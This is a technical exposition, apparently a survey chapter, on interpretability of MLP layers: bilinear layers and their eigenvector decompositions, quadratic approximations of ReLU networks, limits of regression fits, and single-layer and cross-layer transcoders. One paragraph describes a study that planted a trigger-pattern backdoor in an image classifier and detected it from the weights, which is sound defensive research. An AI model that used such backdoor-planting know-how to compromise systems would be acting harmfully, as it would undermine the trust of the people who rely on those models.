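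$$\frac{\partial^2 g(w \cdot x)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j} = w_i\, w_j\; g''(w \cdot x)$$

A fixed table requires $g''$ to be constant, so $g$ can be at most quadratic. ReLU has $g'' = 0$ everywhere except at zero, where it bends, so its inputs interact only when a change in them switches the neuron on or off. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Its $g''$ changes continuously with the input.

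SwiGLU, a gated layer common in current large models, comes closer. Each of its neurons computes

$$(w \cdot x)\,(v \cdot x)\;\sigma(v \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first two factors alone would give fixed pairwise interactions. The third rescales them by an amount that depends on the whole input: about 0.98 when $v \cdot x$ is 4, but 0.02 when it is −4.

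The nonlinearity also forces researchers to work with individual neurons, even though features usually spread over many of them. In a linear map, researchers could switch to coordinates that follow the features, but a change of coordinates on one side of a ReLU does not carry over to the other because $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$ generally differs from $\text{ReLU}(a) + \text{ReLU}(b)$.

Researchers can fit a simpler function to the layer's recorded inputs and outputs, as regression and transcoders do. They can also build the network from layers they can analyze algebraically.

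### A layer made of products

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued for the second course. The bilinear layer drops the gate's nonlinear function, and Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, traces it to 2007 work by Mnih and Hinton. Sharkey pointed out that the layer is nonlinear but can be described with only linear operations and one three-dimensional array of numbers. The framework of Elhage and colleagues, which had left out MLP layers, could then extend to whole transformers. More speculatively, Sharkey hoped that researchers could study how a model constructs its features without having to list them all.

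The derivation is short. Neuron $a$ multiplies two linear functions of the input:

$$(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ai}\, v_{aj}\; x_i x_j$$

With $P$ for the layer's output matrix, output number $k$ is

$$y_k = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\; x_i x_j, \qquad B_{kij} = \sum_a P_{ka}\, w_{ai}\, v_{aj}$$

The array $B$ is the layer's third-order tensor, meaning its entries have three indices. An ordinary MLP layer has no such fixed table. If we repeat the measurement from the ReLU example, the interaction between inputs $i$ and $j$ is $B_{kij} + B_{kji}$, whatever the other inputs are.

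We usually want to understand the layer's output along some direction $u$ in the output space, such as the one that raises the logit of a particular token. Weighting each slice $B_k$ of the tensor by $u_k$ and summing gives a single matrix, $Q = \sum_k u_k B_k$, called the interaction matrix for $u$. The layer's output along $u$ is then $x^\top Q\, x$.

Half of the information in $Q$ is redundant. The products $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ are equal, so only the sum of $Q_{ij}$ and $Q_{ji}$ affects the output, and we can replace both entries by their average:

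$$Q^{\text{sym}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(Q + Q^\top)$$

Symmetrising a bilinear layer's tensor discards only a part that contributes zero to the output on every input. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) shows that two bilinear layers compute the same function if and only if their symmetrised tensors are equal, so layers with very different weight matrices can compute the same function.

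To include biases, we can append a constant 1 to the input vector. Products with that entry supply the linear and constant terms, and the algebra stays the same.

The table is exact but large. A layer with a 512-wide stream and 2,048 neurons has 3.1 million weights, but its tensor has 134 million entries, so we need to summarize it, as with attention heads.

### Eigenvectors for a chosen output

A symmetric matrix always has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and a set of eigenvectors $v_i$ at right angles to one another. Writing $Q$ in terms of them turns the output along $u$ into a sum of squares:

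$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i \cdot x)^2$$

There are no cross terms, so each eigenvector contributes separately, and its eigenvalue sets the size and sign of its contribution. Keeping only the $k$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude gives the best rank-$k$ approximation to $Q$.

The simplest case is a layer that multiplies two inputs, $y = x_1 x_2$. Its interaction matrix before and after symmetrising is

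$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The first belongs to the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, along the sum of the inputs, and the second to $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, along their difference. The decomposition is therefore a familiar identity:

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

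On inputs that are 0 or 1, the two terms behave as follows:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | sum term | difference term | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This layer is an AND gate when its inputs are 0 or 1. One active input excites both eigenvectors equally and their contributions cancel, while two active inputs excite only the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. If the inputs were −1 or 1, the same layer would output 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The weights completely determine the formula, but whether "AND" describes it depends on which inputs the layer receives.

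If no output direction suggests itself, a higher-order singular value decomposition can supply some. An ordinary singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts, each linking one output direction to one input direction, in order of size. To apply it here, one lays out the tensor as a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs:

$$B = \sum_i \sigma_i\; u^{(i)} \otimes q^{(i)}$$

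Each $u^{(i)}$ is an output direction, $\sigma_i$ measures its importance, and $q^{(i)}$ is an interaction matrix, which has eigenvectors of its own.

### Reading an image classifier

Pearce and colleagues first tested this algebra on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer between a linear embedding and a linear output. Because the network is so shallow, the output directions, one for each class, come directly from the weights. The researchers can also use the embedding matrix to draw every eigenvector as an image.

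On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the leading eigenvector for each digit resembled either the whole digit or one of its characteristic strokes. The first two positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 matched its top stroke at different positions, and the next two matched the bottom segment. Negative eigenvectors matched evidence against the digit, such as an upward curve at the top right where a 5 should have a horizontal line. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the eigenvectors matched edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

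Few of the eigenvectors matter. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a classifier with a width of 300, and it lost less than 1% of its accuracy. The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. When no output direction was given in advance, the higher-order decomposition found one that separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a strong vertical line, from 5, which has a horizontal line. For MNIST, this decomposition was no easier to interpret than analyzing each digit separately.

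The pictures were this clear only because of how the researchers trained the networks. Without added noise in the training images, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, a sign that the network had overfitted. It is useful that reading the weights exposed the overfitting without any test images, but an exact decomposition of a carelessly trained layer can still make little sense to a human.

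Pearce and colleagues also tried their method on a harder task with a known rule. In 2023 Stephen Casper had challenged researchers to work out how a classifier had learned to label MNIST images "true" or "false". The hidden rule was that an image is "true" if it closely resembles one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Earlier solvers had needed a combination of methods, the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues' method does not work on the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. The matching eigenvector reproduced the target picture. Because its contribution is a square, it responds equally to the picture and the negative. A learned bias set the threshold.

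The method did succeed, but the test somewhat favoured it. The researchers already knew the answer, and a rule of the form "resembles this or its opposite" is almost exactly a squared dot product. A rule that no quadratic function can express would have been a harder test.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to predict how the network would respond to images outside the data. They built adversarial masks, which are patterns that cause misclassification when added to an image, without training anything or running the network. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so instead of adding one directly, they took the ten leading positive eigenvectors and calculated a pattern $m_i$ for each, with $v_i \cdot m_i = 1$ and $v_j \cdot m_i = 0$ for all the others. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and pushed the network's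 answers towards 3. In a network trained without noise, a mask confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images also worked.

### Features in language models

For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLP layers and 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers, and used the weights to calculate how input features combine into output features.

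The main example is a circuit that reverses sentiment. One output feature becomes active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the logits of "good", "safe" and "nice". In its interaction matrix, features for negation words have strong positive entries with features that would otherwise raise words like "bad". Entries between features of the same kind are small, so the output feature needs both kinds to be active. The two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, nearly equal and opposite, as in the product $x_1 x_2$. A sentiment feature by itself excites both eigenvectors, and their contributions cancel. When a negation word is also present, the positive eigenvector contributes more.

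These two eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66 on inputs where the feature was active, and 0.76 among the larger activations. A correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, and the researchers say that they "cherry-pick" this circuit.

They therefore also tested many features from this model and two larger ones trained on 32 billion tokens of web text. One of the larger models has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 335 million. In an MLP layer about two thirds of the way up each model, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of around 0.65, and with two eigenvectors most features exceeded 0.75. These figures again cover only inputs on which the feature is active. Correlations are generally lower on other inputs, so the approximation is better at predicting how strongly a feature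 responds than at distinguishing weak responses from none.

The result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In a further experiment, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the output of the same layer in the 16-layer model, each for twice as long as the one before. The autoencoders differed little by the usual measures, with normalised reconstruction error falling only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation with the two-eigenvector approximation rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

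The layer's weights were the same in all five cases, and only the set of output directions changed. With poorly trained directions, the weights looked far more complicated. Pearce and colleagues list this dependence on the autoencoder's data as a limitation of their method. If a mechanism acts only on text missing from that data, the dictionary may have no direction for it, in which case nobody will compute its matrix.

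### When features overlap

Eigenvectors have to be at right angles, and features in superposition are not. Suppose an output responds to two features with directions $a$ and $b$, both of length 1 and 60 degrees apart:

$$(a \cdot x)^2 + (b \cdot x)^2$$

The eigenvectors of the interaction matrix point along $a + b$, with eigenvalue 1.5, and along $a - b$, with eigenvalue 0.5, rather than along $a$ or $b$. The resulting sum of squares equals the original on every input, so a researcher cannot tell from the matrix that the layer was built from $a$ and $b$. Many different pairs of directions give the same function, and preferring one requires an extra assumption, such as that only a few features are active at once.

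Pearce and colleagues expect this problem to be worst when many eigenvalues are large. They don't guarantee that an eigenvector represents a single thing, and they suggest applying sparse dictionary methods to the tensor itself. Their earlier paper describes an example even in MNIST, where one eigenvector for the digit 1 has positive and negative regions that match 1s with different slants. Either region alone can produce a large response because the input's projection onto the eigenvector is squared.

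### Stacking layers

A bilinear layer computes products of two inputs, which have degree two. Each further layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs together and doubles the degree, so $L$ layers reach degree $2^L$. For 32 layers, that is more than four billion. Even for three layers with a width of 256 and ten outputs, the full tensor of coefficients would have about $2 \times 10^{20}$ entries.

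Multiple layers can be decomposed by treating each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer below and decomposing again. This yields a tree of eigenvectors, with up to 90,000 in the lower layer for each digit in a two-layer MNIST network of width 300. That network turned out to be simple, typically with one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue per digit in the upper layer. But Pearce and colleagues wrote in that paper that the method was unlikely to be useful for very large models, or for realistic ones with attention.

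*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that diagonalises a stack of bilinear layers as a whole without writing out the large tensor. The algorithm works upwards, changing coordinates at each layer without changing the network's function, and then ranks the dimensions at every level by how much they contribute to the complete network. On a three-layer classifier for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it could discard about 70% of the dimensions with no loss of accuracy and about 90% with a small loss.

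Decomposing each layer on its own would have missed most of this. By one measure of effective dimension, each level used between 83 and 229 dimensions in the separate decompositions and between 2 and 13 in the joint one. The separate counts are higher because a layer may compute many things that later layers ignore. The joint decomposition also showed that the first two layers were almost linear, since products with the constant input made up about 90% of the size of their interaction matrices. This shallow structure is easier to interpret, and the paper warns that deeper models may contain interactions across many layers that are much harder to interpret. The running time is manageable for small networks, but it grows with the fourth power of the width, so a network 16 times as wide would take about 65,000 times as long.

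Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the same kind of recursion to compare two networks by their weights alone. Their tensor similarity score equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. To test it, they trained a bilinear SVHN classifier and then added a backdoor by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling them "9". The attack succeeded 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then calculated how sharply different similarity measures separated versions of the network from before and after the backdoor was added. Comparing outputs on clean images gave 0.09, and comparing the raw weight matrices gave 0.15. The tensor similarity score gave 0.24, and 0.43 when they restricted it to the output for the digit 9.

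This is good evidence that exact algebra can detect behaviour that ordinary inputs never trigger. However, the method needs a version of the network from before the attack, and it points to the affected output without revealing the diamond. It also assumes a distribution of inputs, because the score is the average agreement between the two networks over standard Gaussian inputs. The score can be computed from the weights because the average of a polynomial over a Gaussian has an exact formula.

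To extend the method to transformers, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also have to replace the softmax in attention, since a bilinear MLP layer leaves it in place. They use the product of two linear attention patterns. They acknowledge that the requirement excludes most state-of-the-art architectures.

### What bilinear layers cost

Anyone who wants these readings for a useful model must build it with bilinear layers or convert it, so the loss in performance matters. It appears to be small. Shazeer trained versions of a 12-layer text-to-text transformer with different MLP layers, all with the same number of parameters and the same computation. The task was to fill in missing passages, and the measure was the average loss per token on unseen text, where lower is better:

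| MLP layer | Loss |
|---|---|
| GELU | 1.679 |
| ReLU | 1.677 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 |

The bilinear layer beat both classic layers and did slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found a similar gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU on TinyStories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, and SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. With equal computing time, the losses were nearly equal, at 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU.

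In a newer and larger comparison, *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (Riggs, 2026) measured how much web text models of about 500 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about the same. Models that also replaced the softmax in attention needed about 4% more data and had 10% more parameters. The variants did much worse at a smaller size, which Riggs attributes to settings that others had tuned for ordinary attention at that size. Riggs's estimate for the attention variant ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. The bilinear networks of Dooms and colleagues were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate on house numbers than ReLU networks of the same depth.

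An existing model can also be converted to use bilinear layers. SwiGLU's gate becomes linear when one of its parameters is set to zero. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, lowered this parameter to zero over 120 million tokens, and trained for another 280 million. The loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its original gate, and the gap was still shrinking. As with removing normalisation from GPT-2, the result is a different model, so its weights do not describe the original. These experiments stop at about a billion parameters, so they do not show how much bilinear layers would raise the loss in the largest models.

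### A polynomial for an ordinary layer

The remaining option is to keep the ordinary layer and find the quadratic function closest to it. Closeness has to be measured over some set of inputs, normally a sample of data. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) instead assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a given mean and covariance. Choosing a Gaussian requires the fewest assumptions beyond that mean and covariance.

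The best linear approximation is the one that least-squares regression would find with unlimited data:

$$f(x) \approx M x + \alpha, \qquad M = \text{Cov}[f(x), x]\;\text{Cov}[x]^{-1}$$

Belrose and Rigg calculate the covariances from the weights instead of estimating them. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian as well, and a result called Stein's lemma reduces the covariance between a neuron's output and the layer's input to the neuron's average slope. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so its average slope is the probability $p_a$ that the neuron is on. The solution is then

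$$M = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}(p)\,W_{\text{in}}$$

The linear approximation's matrix is the product of the two weight matrices, with each neuron weighted by how often it would be active. The quadratic approximation comes from solving the same kind of problem with all products $x_i x_j$ added to the inputs. Like a bilinear layer, it has an interaction matrix with eigenvectors for every output direction. The formulas also cover GELU and gated layers.

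A single neuron gives a feel for the accuracy. If its input $z$ follows a standard Gaussian, the best quadratic is roughly

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.2 + 0.5\,z + 0.2\,z^2$$

The approximation accounts for 97% of the variance, compared with 73% for the best straight line. It gives 0.9 instead of 1 at $z = 1$, and 2.7 instead of 0 at $z = -5$. It is good where the assumed distribution puts most of its weight, but can be badly wrong far outside that region. A fit to recorded data has the same weakness.

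Belrose and Rigg tested the method on an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, even at the end of training. The linear approximation began to fit the network much less well after 500 to 1,000 training steps and kept getting worse until about step 4,000. The quadratic one fitted about as well throughout that period, so the network was apparently learning features that a quadratic function can express but a linear one cannot.

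An approximation can have high explained variance and still miss what the network relies on, so they also tested the effect of removing the linear approximation's most important input directions from the test images. After they removed four directions, the original ReLU network was right less than half of the time. After they removed ten, out of 784 dimensions, it was close to guessing, although people could still recognise the digits.

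The test supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, MNIST suits the Gaussian assumption unusually well. A mixture of Gaussians, one per digit, produces images that people find hard to tell from real ones, and the variance figures come from images drawn from such a mixture. Second, the quadratic was only partly calculated. With 784 pixels there are 307,720 products, and solving for all their coefficients exactly would have taken too much computation for realistic covariances. Belrose and Rigg instead solved the easy case of a standard Gaussian and then adjusted the coefficients by training on artificial samples from the mixture. They consider degree two the highest that is practical to calculate exactly at the widths of modern networks, and they leave transformers to future work. The Gaussian assumption looks less safe for transformers, because if a residual stream holds many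 features that are each rarely active, its vectors may be far from Gaussian in the directions that matter.

Their result also bears on whether bilinear layers learn cleaner structure than ordinary ones, or the same structure in a form that can be analyzed with algebra. The ReLU network for MNIST was already close to quadratic, and the leading eigenvectors of its approximation also looked like digits. The clean eigenvectors of bilinear MNIST models may therefore be due as much to the task as to the layer. When Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, it learned a solution based on a few regular frequencies, the same kind that researchers had earlier found in ordinary networks. Answering the question directly would require training both kinds of layer on the same task and comparing what they learned, but Dooms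 and colleagues compared their bilinear models with ReLU networks only on accuracy. The literature is still small. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts three substantive works that apply tensor methods to interpretability, including the bilinear MLP work.

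## What a fit to recorded activations can and cannot determine

Researchers more commonly analyze an ordinary MLP layer by fitting a simpler function to its recorded activations. The errors such a fit can make also occur in linear regression, where we can calculate them exactly.

### Directions missing from the data

Suppose a component computes $y = 2x_1 + 5x_2$, and every recorded input has $x_1 = x_2$. Any two weights that sum to 7 then fit the data perfectly. The usual choice is the pair with the smallest sum of squares (the minimum-norm solution), which here is (3.5, 3.5). Gradient descent also ends there if it starts from zero. This fit correctly gives 7 at the input (1, 1), but at (1, −1) it gives 0 instead of −3.

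For the general case, let the columns of $X$ be the recorded inputs and let $M$ be the component's true matrix, so that the recorded outputs are $Y = MX$ without any noise. The minimum-norm solution is

$$\hat M = Y X^{+} = M\,X X^{+} = M P$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$ and $P$ projects a vector onto the span of the recorded inputs, which contains every weighted sum of them. The fit equals the true matrix on that span and is zero at right angles to it, so its error on a new input $x$ is $M(x - Px)$. According to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), least squares is guaranteed to have a single solution only when the recorded inputs span the whole space.

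A researcher can compute $P$ from the inputs alone and list the directions about which the fit has no information. Some of these are harmless because no text can produce them. For instance, layer normalisation subtracts the mean, so just after that step the entries of every vector sum to zero, and no vector has a component along the direction in which all entries are equal. Other directions are missing only from the sample, and the fit may be wrong on text that produces them.

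With billions of samples, a direction is more likely to be rare than absent. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a variance of about 1 but typically differ by only 0.1. We can write the component as $3.5(x_1 + x_2) - 1.5(x_1 - x_2)$. Exact least squares would now find the true weights, 2 and 5. But the weights (3.5, 3.5) still explain more than 99.9% of the variance in the output, so the true weights have almost no advantage under a method that accepts a little error in return for a simpler answer, as sparse methods do.

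### A straight line through a bent function

If the component is nonlinear, the best linear fit also depends on where the inputs lie. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) works this out for $y = x^2$. The best line has a slope of 0 for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, a slope of 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of −1 for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 0. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) gives the general rule that the fitted slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true response is nonlinear.

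For a ReLU with a Gaussian input, the slope is the probability that the unit is on, by the same lemma that Belrose and Rigg use for whole layers. With a variance of 1, the best line changes as follows:

| Mean of the input | Slope | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 99.5% |

The line in the last row fits well for inputs near 2, but at an input of −3 it gives −2.9, while the unit gives 0. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) warns that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range of inputs. It adds that with many input variables, it can be virtually impossible to diagnose the effect of a change in their distribution from summaries of each variable. Two teams could therefore fit the same MLP layer, one on legal text and the other on program code, and get different matrices, each the best possible for its sample.

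### Linearising at a single input

Instead of averaging over a sample, we can linearise the layer around one recorded input $x$. The Jacobian is the matrix of the layer's partial derivatives at that point:

$$J(x) = W_{\text{out}}\;\text{diag}\big(g'(W_{\text{in}}x)\big)\;W_{\text{in}}$$

A small change $\delta$ in the input then changes the output by about $J(x)\,\delta$. With a ReLU, the middle matrix has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The approximation is then exact as long as $\delta$ doesn't switch any neuron on or off.

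In the earlier two-by-two example with a ReLU between its matrices, the neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ and write to the output along (2, 0) and (−1, 3). At the input (−2, 1) only the second neuron is on, and the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is zero, so raising $x_1$ should not change the output, but this holds only until $x_1$ reaches −1. At (0, 1), the first neuron is also on, and the output has moved from (−1, 3) to (1, 3).

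The Jacobian is computed from the weights, but which neurons contribute to it depends on the recorded input. If the inputs are Gaussian, the best linear fit is the average of the Jacobians over the distribution. This average may not equal the Jacobian at any single input. For example, a ReLU's average slope can be 0.5, although its slope at each input is either 0 or 1.

### Events that the sample never contains

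If an event has probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$, which is 5% when $np = 3$. So if the event doesn't appear in $n$ samples, its frequency could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used, this limit is one in 2.7 billion. An event with that frequency would occur about 375 times in a trillion tokens.

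Tokens from the same document are not independent, which makes this figure too optimistic. If the event depends on a property of the whole document, such as its language, we have to count documents instead of tokens. At 1,000 tokens each, 8 billion tokens make 8 million documents, and the limit rises to one document in 2.7 million. The rule also assumes that later text comes from the same source as the sample, so it does not cover inputs that someone deliberately chose for being unusual. An event that occurs only once or twice in the sample also adds so little to the average error that the fit may not capture it.

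### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced an MLP layer with a much wider one in which only a few units are active at a time. This substitute, the transcoder, computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_d z + b_d$$

To train it, they ran the language model on text and recorded each vector $x$ that entered the layer and each vector that left it. They then adjusted the transcoder's weights to reduce

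$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \lVert z \rVert_1$$

These are the two penalties of a sparse autoencoder, with the layer's output as the target in place of the input. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

A ReLU layer's own neurons already form a transcoder with zero error. But if many of them are active at once, the sparsity penalty is large, and training favours a different function that activates fewer units and gives nearly the same outputs on the sample. The sparsity that makes a transcoder readable therefore also pushes it away from how the layer computes its outputs.

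Transcoders make connections between features simple. Suppose we want to know how strongly a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP layer drives a feature after it. Between two autoencoders, the path runs through the layer's nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection is a Jacobian that changes with the input. A transcoder feature takes a dot product with the residual stream, which is the sum of everything written to it. Leaving normalisation aside, an earlier feature therefore contributes its activation, which depends on the text, times a fixed weight. Golimblevskaia and colleagues later built on this split between activation and weight.

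Features can also affect one another through attention. If $e$ is the later feature's input direction, a head that attends from position $i$ to position $j$ contributes

$$A_{ij}\; e^\top W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention $A_{ij}$ as given and do not explain how the head computed it.

The weight is fixed because the transcoder is a fixed function. It describes the transcoder on all inputs, but it describes the model's MLP layer only on inputs where the transcoder is accurate. The claim that the weight gives information about the layer's behaviour across all inputs is therefore too strong.

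Transcoders did well on the usual measures. Dunefsky and colleagues trained them for GPT-2 small and for Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, substituted each transcoder for the MLP layer it was trained to imitate, and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did as well as sparse autoencoders or better, although the researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. In a blind comparison, 41 of 50 transcoder features seemed interpretable, against 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

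One of their case studies is less favourable to transcoders. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37, and one late MLP layer plays a large part in this. With fewer than 24 features or neurons, transcoder features reproduced the behaviour better than the layer's own neurons did. Adding the 24th feature made the transcoder's performance much worse, because that feature raised the logits of all years about equally. Even without it, the transcoder did not fully match the original model.

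### Features that write to several layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at the AI company Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the stream at one layer but may contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ for the predicted output of the MLP there,

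$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{e}^{\ell}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{d}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

JumpReLU passes on a number that exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise gives zero. All layers train together, because the prediction for one layer depends on features from all the earlier ones. The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{d,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

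in which $W_{d,i}^{\ell}$ collects everything that feature $i$ writes. The tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the features that are clearly active. Their largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and an error of about 11.5%. For the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

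Replacing all the MLP layers at once is a much harder test than replacing one, because each transcoder then receives inputs distorted by the others, which it was not trained on. In the 18-layer model, the full replacement and the original had the same most likely next token for 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases.

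To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, keep its attention patterns and normalisation divisors constant, and add a correction at each layer and position for the transcoders' errors. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the corrections absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The match would be just as exact with useless features, so it is no evidence that the transcoders' features are useful.

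With everything else held constant, the influence of one feature on another is linear up to the receiving feature's threshold. Ameisen and colleagues draw these influences as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (or error nodes) and the predicted token. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

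where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every path from one to the other along the stream and through attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold. The weight itself now depends on the prompt, since any path through a head includes recorded attention.

Holding attention constant can leave the interesting part out of an explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that a head attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". Reading the QK circuit of a small attention-only model had explained this behaviour four years earlier.

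### How closely the replacements match

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. Completeness is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by importance. The replacement score is the share of influence on the prediction that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node. If every node receives a fifth of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.8, but only about half of the influence remains after three steps because a fifth is lost at each one.

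This is why writing to several layers helps. For one prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for the graph from single-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. For a different prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the single-layer one. However, the shorter paths are partly an artefact. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph has a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer graph merges into features in the first layer. Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforce each other along the single-layer chain, and if the model really does this, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

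The error is still large in the newest results. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. The transcoders keep the 360 strongest features per token, and training determines how those features are distributed over the layers. The transcoders left 27% of the variance unexplained on average, and around 40% in the hardest middle layers. The graphs scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement.

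Doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. Zhuo and colleagues also left out tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of them the first token of a text, from both training and evaluation, so their figures do not cover these tokens.

A less accurate version can get a higher replacement score. In the same experiments, a version with 32% of the variance unexplained scored higher than one with 28%, because it had more active features through which influence could flow. Agreement on the next token varies even more with the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on a narrow set of task prompts. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs without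 any corrections. The pictures kept their composition and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

None of these figures measures whether the substitute works in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness, and they acknowledge that a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function. They tested faithfulness by changing features and comparing the effects. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The same change made in the original and in the local replacement model had effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Researchers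 can check faithfulness directly in small networks with a known mechanism, and transcoders trained on these networks have sometimes shown the wrong mechanism.

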